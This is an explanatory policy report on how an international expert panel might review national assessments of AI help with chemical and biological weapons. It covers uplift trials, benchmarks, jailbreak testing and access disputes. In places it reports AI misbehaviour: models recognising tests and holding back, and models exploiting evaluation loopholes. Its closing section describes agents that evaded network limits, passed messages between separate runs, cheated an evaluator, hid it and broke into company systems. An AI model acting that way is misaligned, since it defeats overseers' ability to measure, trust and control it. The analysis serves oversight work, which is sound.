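# International expert review of national AI weapons-risk assessments

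## What would an international panel review, and why would states want one?

Governments already test whether AI models help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Britain's AI Security Institute does this work, and the United States, Japan, Singapore and several other countries have similar institutes. Each government decides for itself what to test, how much effort to put in and how much to publish. That matters less while the results only guide domestic policy, but if states agreed to ban AI help with such weapons, every signatory would depend on the others' results. One proposal is a multinational review panel of experts that would read each government's findings and judge the work behind them, without testing models itself.

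As of December 2026, no such panel exists, and no treaty specifically bans AI assistance with weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban the weapons themselves and forbid states from helping others get them. Neither text mentions AI models or sets a test for them.

### Uplift

The tests try to measure uplift, which is how much more able a person is to make or use a weapon with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have. For example, a model that repeats a page of a textbook gives no uplift to somebody who already owns the textbook.

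Suppose 100 people without laboratory training attempt the same task with the same time limit. Fifty of them, chosen at random, can use the internet and an AI model, while the other 50 can use only the internet. Fifteen people succeed in the group with the model, and five in the group without it. The success rates are 30% and 10%, so the model's uplift on this task is 20 percentage points.

Researchers call this an uplift study. They can't use making a real weapon as the task, and even a closely related task is awkward. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey commissioned by governments, points out that running or publishing such a study may break national security law or the two weapons conventions. Researchers therefore often use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria or synthesising a medicine. Someone then has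 to argue that skill at the substitute task is evidence of skill at making a weapon.

The size of the trial also matters. Suppose it had only 20 people, with one success out of ten in the internet group and three out of ten in the model group, the same rates as before. If the model made no difference, the same four people would have succeeded in either group, and the lottery would still put at least three of them in the model group about 29% of the time. The corresponding split in the trial with 100 people would happen about 1% of the time. A statistician would correctly report that the small trial showed "no significant difference", because "significant" here means hard to explain by luck, not large. But the small trial's result is also compatible with a model that triples the success rate.

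Published studies already have this problem. Bengio and colleagues report that earlier uplift studies found either no effect or a small one that was generally not statistically significant. They also note that these studies had few, possibly unrepresentative participants and quickly became outdated as models improved. A later trial found that models without the relevant safeguards helped substantially with tasks used as stand-ins for acquiring a biological weapon.

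Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or exercises with a scoring key, cost much less than human trials but measure uplift less directly. On one benchmark, OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. That does not necessarily mean a novice with o3 could make a virus. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) relays an argument from the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that does badly on a test of a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is very different from helping a non-expert do the work.

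### Elicitation and weak testing

Righetti's inference from a bad score to likely safety depends on how hard the testers tried to get a good one. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning (extra training for a particular purpose) and effort that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. A model asked a blunt question once may refuse or answer badly, but the same model may do far better with better prompts, a search tool and a hundred attempts. Scholefield and colleagues note that changing the prompt alone can shift benchmark results considerably. Bengio and colleagues cite reports of outsiders who built extra software around a model and got more hacking ability out of it than pre-release tests had shown.

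So a low score may mean that the model can't do the task, or that the testers didn't get the model to do it. The model may also have behaved differently because it recognized the test. Models have become better at telling a test from real use, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release as a result.

Testing is weak if it would miss real uplift, whether through poor design, low effort, too few participants or deliberate neglect. The definition covers both honest and dishonest failures because an underfunded institute that had the model for four days and a ministry that preferred not to know could both report "no significant uplift".

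### A state that marks its own work

A national assessment is a government's written finding on how much weapons uplift one or more AI models provide, with supporting evidence. The national evaluator is the body that produces or commissions the assessment.

In a hypothetical case, State A has signed an agreement promising that AI models under its jurisdiction will not assist weapons-making. The national evaluator files a 40-page summary, concluding that a new model from a company in State A gives "no significant uplift". The evidence consists of benchmark scores, a human trial with 20 volunteers, and the developer's report on its own tests. The summary includes the scores and the number of volunteers, but omits the prompts, the transcripts, and how long the testers spent trying to get more out of the model.

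State B, a rival, reads the 40 pages and wants to rerun the tests, but it would need both the model and the test material. The public can use only a version behind safety filters, so State B would be measuring the filters along with the model, and State A's company guards few things more closely than the unfiltered version. (If the company had released the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, State B could download them.) Good questions about weapons work, with their answer keys, are dangerous in themselves, so State A has every reason to classify them. Bengio and colleagues observe that evaluators already report biological and chemical results in varying detail, or withhold them entirely, because they are sensitive.

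State B is left with State A's promise and a certificate that State A issued itself. State A may be honest, but it has an incentive to find low uplift, because a finding of high uplift would oblige it to restrict a valuable product. State B therefore can't take the finding on trust.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI work if they can't trust others to do the same, since one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. One-sided restraint would also do little to reduce some risks. If a terrorist can get help from a model in State B, State A's precautions with its own models don't protect anyone, including State A's citizens.

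Baker and colleagues mostly propose ways to enforce rules on AI: security features inside AI chips, devices that monitor the traffic between chips, and programmes for whistleblowers. One rule they consider, which is close to State A's promise, would require the most advanced models to be tested before large-scale release for how far they widen access to weapons of mass destruction. These mechanisms, if they worked, could show which model a state tested and what it scored, but not whether the test was any good. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave the question of whether a technical rule meets the policy concern to separate analysis.

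That separate analysis is roughly the panel's job. A panel could also start with documents, whereas much of the hardware does not exist yet. It could offer State B the opinion of scientists whom State B has more reason to trust than State A's officials, but it could not offer a guarantee. The UK institute said in 2024, in a passage that Scholefield and colleagues quote, that evaluations cannot currently certify that a system is safe. The same limit applies to a panel that reviews evaluations, so the most it could say of State A's model is that the testing was good enough to support the conclusion.

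### Do governments want this?

Few states seem to want such a panel at present. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, sees growing calls for an agreement but little interest among governments in a formal one. An agreement would need a shared sense of threat, like the one the Cuban Missile Crisis gave American and Soviet leaders, and in his view China and Russia appear unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States. He adds that every extra participant makes agreement harder, and that non-governmental participants risk turning negotiations into seminars. This last concern applies directly to a panel of scientists, though less so if the panel comes in after the states have settled the terms. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about timing, and cite the same crisis and the response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, as signs that a large enough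 shock can produce deep cooperation fairly quickly, even between rivals. Both could be right, in which case it would matter whether a workable design was ready when the shock came.

Governments discussed related AI issues in the autumn of 2026, but the reports cited here mention neither a ban on AI help with weapons-making nor a review of national tests. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons that same week ended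 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is not settled.

### Four activities that are easy to confuse

"International expert panel" can describe very different jobs, and a government that agrees to one of them may think it has agreed to another.

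| Activity | What the experts produce | Do they judge a particular state? | Do they gather their own evidence on site or by testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising science | An account of what existing research shows | No | No |
| Advising an organisation | Answers to questions from its head or its members | Not normally | Not normally |
| Reviewing a state's work | A judgement on how well that state did it | Yes | No tests; visits in some systems |
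| Inspecting or retesting | Findings of their own about what the state has or does | Yes | Yes |

The *International AI Safety Report* summarises science and makes no specific policy recommendations. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. The report states that uplift trials in general have been too small, but it has no mandate to make that finding about State A's trial. Advice has a narrower role than a summary of the science. The Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, for example, reports to that organisation's Director-General, and a government can ignore the board's advice without being declared at fault.

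Inspection is at the other end of the range. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks that states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, sends its own inspectors to measure and count that material. The IAEA reports that it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. The AI equivalent would be foreign scientists running their own tests on State A's model, the kind of review State A is least likely to allow.

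The proposed review panel would do the job described in the third row of the table. Unlike a science report, it would judge a named state's work, and it would have to rely on evidence that state had produced. This arrangement makes the panel easier for states to accept than inspection, but also much easier for them to mislead.

### Correct and complete

According to a paper the IAEA (2013) wrote for its governing board, the standard type of nuclear safeguards agreement gives the agency the right and the obligation to verify both the correctness and the completeness of a state's declarations. Inspectors verify correctness by checking whether the declared material is still where it should be. Completeness concerns what the state has left out, such as a second stock of material or an undeclared plant.

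Iraq showed why the second check matters. Inspectors had been visiting its declared material for years under a safeguards agreement when the IAEA uncovered a covert weapons programme in 1991. In 1995, according to a timeline from the US Department of Energy (2021), the agency's board reaffirmed that safeguards agreements should be designed to verify completeness as well as correctness. Undeclared activity is still a problem. In June 2025 the head of the IAEA reported that three undeclared locations in Iran had belonged to a structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s.

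Even with inspectors, it is much harder to establish that a state has declared all its nuclear material than to check the material it has declared. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 states, each of which had accepted an additional protocol that gives the agency more information and access to more places. In another 92 states with the standard agreement, 61 of which also had the protocol in force, the agency could reach that conclusion only for declared material.

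Baker and colleagues make nearly the same distinction for AI, between verifying that the declared uses of large computing facilities comply with the rules and verifying that there are no undeclared uses. Correctness covers more for State A's filing than it does for uranium. The scores must be true and come from the model that the company released. The tests must also be strong enough to support the conclusion, a requirement with no real counterpart in weighing a drum of nuclear material. A filing can be wrong about uplift even if every number in it is accurate, so the panel would need scientists as well as auditors.

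State A's 40-page summary could be free of errors and still be incomplete. It covers one model, but State A's companies may have others, including models they use only internally or a version of the same model with further training in biology. The national evaluator may also have run an earlier trial that came out differently and not reported it. To judge whether the summary is complete, the panel would need a list of State A's models and tests from another source, such as company disclosures, whistleblowers or the intelligence services of other states.

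## What goes into a national assessment, and how much of it comes from the developers?

State A's hypothetical summary was based on benchmark scores, a trial with volunteers and a report from the developer. Real evaluators also ask specialists to try to get dangerous help from a model, and they try to break its safeguards. Someone then has to decide whether the results exceed a threshold.

Companies contribute to nearly everything that goes into a national assessment. A developer-supplied evaluation is a test that the company behind the model designed, ran or reported. Any one of the three is enough, because a government can run a test itself and still use the company's questions, its settings or a version of the model that only the company could provide.

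### Benchmarks and expert red-teaming

Companies, universities and governments all write benchmarks, usually at their own expense. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has two private sets, one in chemistry and one in biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, human experts scored 48% on the chemistry questions and 38% on the biology ones, and the best models beat the experts' score by up to 60%. AISI also asks models to write plans for laboratory work. Other models grade the plans out of ten, and a score below five means something essential is missing. To check the grades, AISI had some of the plans tried out in a laboratory.

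Private questions are useful because a developer can't train its model on them. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), mixes private and public tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a Chinese model, used one set of science questions from researchers at New York University and another from OpenAI, whose own GPT-5.5 was among the models compared. OpenAI therefore chose what that second benchmark measures, though the scores may still be sound.

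In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model at length, try to get around its refusals and judge whether the answers would help somebody build a weapon. Governments use their own staff or hire experts, as do companies testing their own models. An expert can follow up a promising answer, which isn't possible with a fixed list of questions. But the result is harder to check, because it depends on who the experts were, how long they had and what they counted as useful. A reviewer who reads only "our experts found no significant help" learns almost nothing about these.

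### Human uplift trials

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public uplift trial in a working laboratory. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, designed and ran the trial. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading AI companies set up, and Sentinel Bio, which supports work on biological risks. The researchers consulted the funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication.

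Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for parts of making a virus. Of the participants, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous questions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

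The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The groups differ by only one person, so the result is very weak evidence about whether the models helped.

Several secondary results did favour the model group. On the task of growing cells, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a difference that met the standard. The model group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing how few people had finished,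 they fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together. Its best estimate was that the model group's success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times the internet group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 (the models reduce success) to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues conclude that the models of mid-2025 did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex laboratory work, but were associated with a modest benefit. They think their data probably rule out an average effect above about 2.6 times. They don't conclude that the models were safe, and they warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and its participants often used the models badly. In the model group, 40% never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

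The trial was also too small, given how few participants succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that, at the internet group's actual rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, roughly a rise from 7% to 12%. Yet this was a careful trial, with more than seven times as many people as State A's.

Tests on paper give very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which covers work done entirely on a computer, access to models raised novices' accuracy from roughly 5% to over 17%, or about four times the odds of a correct answer. The exception was one long virology exercise, which showed no real difference between the groups. When AISI asked non-experts to write a plan for a virology procedure, those with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible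 one.

AISI adds that in its internal studies novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more did better. Hong and colleagues found no such link between use and success in the cell-growing task. AISI may have used better models, easier tasks or more motivated volunteers, but it gave no figures for these studies, so outsiders can't tell. The choice of task can determine the result before anybody runs the test, which is a practical problem for a review panel. Without falsifying anything, a government could get a low number by commissioning a short laboratory trial or a high one by setting a written exam.

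### Safeguards and thresholds

A model that can provide detailed information about weapons may still refuse to do so, so evaluators test refusals separately. AISI does this with the companies' cooperation, and they can then fix the weaknesses it finds. By its December 2025 report, AISI had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that works across many kinds of forbidden request, in every system it had tested. The effort required varied a lot. For two models released six months apart, an expert needed ten minutes to get forbidden biological answers from the first and more than seven hours for the second.

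CAISI ran a different kind of test on GLM-5.2, using a private list of sensitive biological questions. The model answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were right, so a model that confidently gave useless instructions would do as badly as one that gave working ones. The test is evidence of willingness to help, and a national assessment would need other evidence to show that the help was useful.

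GLM-5.2 is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download and alter it. CAISI points out that users can strip the refusals from such a model, so CAISI's results show only what people can get by clever prompting. Findings about safeguards therefore provide very little reassurance about open-weight models, and the assessment has to rely on findings about capability.

The last step is to judge the model against a threshold, and companies have more influence over this step than any other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model crossed one threshold because it could meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell below another because it could not replace the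 rare experts whom a novel weapon would require. Anthropic set both thresholds and decided whether its model crossed them. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published a month earlier, lists an update to the threshold for novel weapons. Companies can have good reasons to revise a threshold, and an update may make it stricter, but a state that relied on the judgement would need to know which version applied.

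Governments have not fully replaced developers' risk thresholds with their own. AISI states that it assesses models' chemical and biological capabilities "relative to labs' own risk thresholds", among other things. If two companies set different thresholds, the same test result could breach one company's but not the other's. An agreement between states would need a common threshold, and the panel could not review assessments consistently without one.

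### What governments have published

| Body | Published in 2025–26 | Chemical and biological content | Whose tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Trends across more than 30 systems | Knowledge, laboratory planning, help to novices, safeguards | Its own |
| CAISI (US) | Assessments of named Chinese models | Mainly whether a model answers sensitive biology questions | Its own, set beside the developer's claims |
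| AI Office (EU) | A code of practice for developers | A duty to assess these risks | The developers', with a power to test |
| World Internet Conference, with Beijing-AISI (China) | A survey of AI risks and of 24 countries' readiness | Dangerous capabilities as one risk among many | Other people's |

The report from Britain's AISI has the broadest published results on the subject. Before publishing it, AISI had mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies. But the report gives only totals and trends. AISI did not set out to compare particular models or developers, and it withheld the details of its most dangerous tasks. So even this report is not a national assessment of the sort that State A filed.

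CAISI does name models. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. Its capability tests covered hacking, software, general science and mathematics, while biological risk came up only in the refusal test. An earlier CAISI evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, covered the same four subjects. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of a third Chinese model, concentrated on hacking.

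A US federal group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) plans to examine new models for demonstrable risks in biosecurity, chemical weapons and hacking. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, a news report from DeepLearning.AI, the group has not disclosed which benchmarks it will use, and the administration has not disclosed its agreements with the companies. The American assessments that other states can read are therefore mostly of Chinese models, although a treaty partner would care more about American ones.

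The European Union starts with the developers' own assessments. Developers who sign the code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks themselves and report to the Commission's AI Office. The EU's AI Act also lets the Commission demand access to a model and evaluate it, for instance when the developer's information is inadequate.

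In China, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) helped lead the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) with researchers from Renmin University and Cambridge. Its risk analysis draws on evaluations by universities and companies, incident records and expert opinion. The contributors do not represent any government, and Chinese ministries or laboratories may hold test results that the report does not use. The contributors examined the public arrangements of 24 countries and found that most were weaker on technical evaluation and verification than on institutions. They want countries to coordinate their evaluations so that the evidence is "comparable, interpretable and reviewable", which is close to what a panel would need.

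### The access dispute of autumn 2026

AISI depends on companies to give it access to their models. In early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that only American organisations received the model and that Anthropic had never bypassed the British testers before. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access. The other version of the model, Fable 5.1, was on general sale, so British testers could in principle use it as ordinary customers, though its stronger safeguards would hinder their testing. State B had the same problem with State A's model.

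OpenAI's Astra did go to AISI for testing that same week. On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later, the news site Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give AISI their new models until US agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the request the next day.

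A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official gave a second reason, "because they're American companies", and said the policy had applied to every new frontier model. If so, AISI was still able to test Astra three weeks earlier, perhaps because the American review had finished in time. Anthropic appeared to go along with the request, and neither company would comment.

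On October 11, the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share unreleased models with AISI. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) cites the Telegraph as reporting that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately and that the restored access also covered Google DeepMind.

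Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. But AISI had already been without Mythos 5.1 for about three weeks when the first report appeared. They also explain that Britain could do little about it because AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and only legislation could give it one.

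Even legislation might not be enough. Britain could bar a company from selling in the UK until AISI had tested its model, and the EU's powers also rest on its market. That works less well when the company's home government has told it to wait and the model is unreleased or sold only to Americans. A state with no leading developer needs permission from both the company and the company's government, and either can withdraw it.

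Britain was better placed than most such states. It is a close American ally, and Bloomberg describes its institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. A minister could lobby Washington and get a result within weeks. Brazil or Kenya could hardly count on that, and a rival such as China could not expect it. If an agreement made access depend on goodwill, most signatories could not check the models that worried them most, and the host government's assessment would be the only one. The states could write a right of access into the agreement, but the United States would have to accept in advance the sort of sharing it suspended in September.

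Open-weight models are an exception. CAISI did not need the Chinese company's permission to test GLM-5.2, and any state with enough computers and skilled staff could have done the same. But open models trail the best closed ones. AISI put the lag at four to eight months in 2025, so testing open models gives a state an independent view only of risks that the best closed models posed months earlier.

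### Should an evaluator rely on the developers' tests?

Developers have better access to their models than anyone else. They can test a model before outsiders know it exists and with every safeguard removed. When CAISI tested American models for its GLM-5.2 report, it had versions without the outer filters, but the refusals the companies had trained into the models were still active and could have lowered the scores.

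Company evaluations are also faster. Anthropic dated its system card September 1, the week of the model's release. CAISI needed 22 days after the release of GLM-5.2, and Hong and colleagues published six months after their last session, when the companies had already moved on to newer models. A national evaluator that refused all company evidence would often describe models that people had stopped using.

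Skill is a weaker reason for having developers run the tests. Developers do know how to get the best out of their own models, but they can supply a prompt without running the test. Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, gave CAISI a prompt for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. Governments can also learn how to get better results from a model. AISI spent two weeks improving the software around one model and raised the model's score on hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points.

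However, a company that wants to sell its model has the same incentive as State A to find low uplift. Companies don't always report low risk. Anthropic's admission that its model could help somebody make a known weapon went against its commercial interest, which makes the admission more believable. Its finding that the model fell short of the higher threshold was in line with that interest, so a reviewer should want to see that finding tested.

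CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is a small example of how company evidence can fall short. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was roughly between that of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI reran two of the benchmarks Z.ai had reported, one in science and one in mathematics, and reproduced the results. But on its own private software test, it found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai had published no results for hacking, safeguards or resistance to hijacking.

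CAISI is hardly a neutral judge of a Chinese competitor, and one report can't show how companies behave in general. Still, the numbers CAISI checked were accurate. The problem was which tests the developer had chosen and which it had left out, and rerunning the company's tests would not have revealed that. Company reports on weapons risks can have similar gaps, and developers may also redact what they do report.

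A national evaluator can reasonably use developer-supplied evaluations if it repeats a sample of them and adds tests that the company did not choose and has not seen. It can accept a company's report that its model is dangerous more readily than a report that it is safe. The panel could judge whether State A's evaluator had done this only if the 40-page summary identified who designed, ran and paid for each test, and which version of the model the company had supplied. If every test was the developer's, State B would have learned little beyond what was in the company's own system card.

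## Do today's international science panels review national work?

None of the three international groups of scientists that write about AI for governments reviews a state's own assessment, though giving one of them that job would be an obvious shortcut. One is the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The other two, the *International AI Safety Report* panel and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, are synthesis panels, which summarise existing research for governments and do not judge individual states. The UN panel came fairly close to reviewing an assessment in September 2026, when it wrote about a single incident involving two companies.

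### The OPCW's scientists

The OPCW carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its board of scientists keeps the Director-General informed about technical developments that affect the treaty. When a subject needs other specialists, the Director-General can set up a temporary working group with its own chair, list of questions and end date. The group reports its findings to the board and makes its recommendations to the Director-General.

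The board's fullest treatment of AI is the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which a 15-member working group published in March after a year's work. The members drew on published research and 26 presentations, three from OPCW staff, ten from within the group and 13 from invited experts. Their terms of reference covered what AI now makes possible in chemistry, what still limits it, which signs might reveal misuse and which tools the OPCW could use itself. The terms did not include any question about a particular government's performance or oblige any state to provide evidence.

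The group divided its work among four subgroups. The subgroup on synthesis and automation studied software that plans how to make a chemical, and laboratories that customers can operate over the internet. Its members warned that combining the two could in principle let somebody produce a complex molecule without handling the ingredients, so monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment would provide only partial information. The other subgroups covered the OPCW's handling of data, the use of AI to predict the properties of chemicals and combine readings from several detectors, and simulations for training inspectors.

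Eight of the group's 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own tools, staff and training. Two concern its continued monitoring of AI and automated laboratories, and four concern outreach. The other two concern capacity building: a training programme for member states, and a scheme that would pair states advanced in AI with those just starting.

The outreach recommendations include a list of indicators of AI misuse. The group's examples are getting or making toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason, unusual queries on synthesis platforms, anonymous access for sensitive questions, and rapid work on new precursors (the chemicals from which others are made). Such a list would help the authorities in State A notice someone misusing a model, but it wouldn't help State B find out whether those authorities had tested the model properly.

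The group does discuss two kinds of AI model evaluation. It wants the OPCW to evaluate how well models can help OPCW staff identify chemicals. It also lists "red-flag" evaluations, which look for dangerous capabilities before release, among the measures that sellers of synthesis software might adopt. This idea comes from research on biological models and is the closest the group comes to a test of weapons uplift. But in the recommendation that follows, the group asks the OPCW only to keep a list of sellers, raise awareness among them and promote "active governance approaches". The group does not ask anyone to review a state's evaluations in any of its 16 recommendations.

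The group could hardly have gone much further. The OPCW acknowledges that it has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, although it could contribute in areas such as certification standards. Hotchkiss and Mousannif, who were involved in the work, describe the analysis in *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* as purely scientific and technical, with political considerations left to the Director-General and the member states. Whether State A's testing is good enough to show that it has kept a promise is partly a scientific question, but the answer would have political consequences whoever gave it.

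The OPCW's permanent staff are a better precedent for reviewing state documents than its advisory board. They process the declarations that member states must make about certain chemicals and facilities. Roughly 90 states submit declarations, which range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Nearly a third of these states use non-standard formats, including handwriting, so staff enter the data by hand. An AI review panel could avoid much of this trouble by agreeing on a common form before the first filing.

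Staff can also check the declarations against each other. If one state declares that it exported a chemical and the importing state declares a different amount, staff can see that something is wrong without visiting either country. This works because two governments have reported the same shipment, whereas a national AI assessment usually has no second report to compare it with. The panel could make a similar comparison if two governments had tested the same open-weight model, but not if only State A's evaluator had access to the model.

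### The *International AI Safety Report*

World leaders mandated the International AI Safety Report at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. A team of more than 30 people, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writes it from existing research. Outside specialists read early drafts. A combined draft then goes to senior researchers, representatives of companies and civil society, and an advisory panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations. Including these reviewers, over 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition.

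The advisory panel gives only technical feedback. The writers accept the comments they think appropriate, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the result. Bengio and colleagues don't explain why the panel's role is limited to this, but the limit lets China, India and Britain nominate somebody without committing themselves to the conclusions, and the writers don't have to negotiate each sentence with more than 30 governments. The arrangement probably depends on the report having no direct consequences for any of those governments. State A can tolerate a survey it dislikes, but it would want far more say over a finding that its own tests were inadequate.

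Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. This is weaker than a finding that the models did help, but it matters because the companies acted on their uncertainty instead of treating it as reassurance. A national evaluator with the same result could report only that it had found no significant uplift.

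Bengio and colleagues describe models that recognise a test and models that exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model will score too high if it finds a way to earn marks without doing the task, and too low if it recognises the test and holds back. A reviewer can't detect either error from the final score, and would therefore need to know how State A's evaluator had looked for both.

Because the survey relies on existing research, it can't weigh results that its writers haven't seen, such as those of AISI's internal studies of novices in the laboratory. It also puts little pressure on secretive governments, since a state can keep a trial's flaws from being discussed in the next edition by not publishing the trial. A review panel would instead need to count a state's failure to file against it.

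The report's secretariat is also shared between AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. AISI's expertise is an advantage for a research survey, but AISI is Britain's national evaluator, and a review panel could not reasonably let it organise the review of its own assessments. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among the companies that commented on the draft. Developers' comments can catch technical mistakes, but a panel would have to disclose any from the developer whose model was under review.

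### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve as individuals, not government representatives. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa of the Philippines. UN News (2026) describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory". UN staff support the panel's work but don't direct it, and the UN does not review or approve its findings.

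In a preliminary report in July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) surveyed seven broad subjects, including security, the economy and human rights. The panel called methods for evaluating AI underdeveloped, and the institutions needed for independent assessments of capability and risk "embryonic". It also found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the leading models. This shortage strengthens the case for pooling scientists in one body. It also suggests that the few countries with enough expertise would have to supply many of the reviewers, even though they would often be the ones under review.

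The report represents a broad consensus, and no panel member has to agree with every point. That works for a survey, because readers can discount a disputed paragraph. A verdict on State A's assessment would be shorter and much more contentious, and State B would want to know whether the panel had split 39 to 1 or 21 to 19. Under its published disclaimer, the report does not affect any UN member's position on any multilateral agreement. A review panel's findings would be of little use unless they could affect those positions.

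The remit of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers AI only "in the non-military domain". A test of whether a commercial chatbot helps a terrorist probably falls within it, and the panel's preliminary report discusses private misuse of biotechnology. But State A could argue that an assessment full of classified weapons knowledge is a military matter, and the panel has no obvious way to overrule State A. The panel's main work will remain general, and it plans its next annual report for a UN meeting on AI governance in May 2027.

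### The brief on the Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around network restrictions and passed messages between runs that were supposed to be separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and they broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed the individual steps.

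The UN panel published a brief on the incident on September 21. Its summary page, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, cites as evidence disclosures by both companies, an investigation by the independent AI evaluator METR, and wider research. Much of this was already public. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) covered OpenAI's technical report on August 26, and METR's report was out by August 28.

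It is unclear whether the panel received any unpublished material. Neither its summary nor its press release mentions interviews, raw logs or private briefings, but "disclosures" could include material that the companies shared in confidence. If the panel relied only on published reports, the brief is a document-only review, meaning one based on written reports and summaries, without raw data, interviews or site visits.

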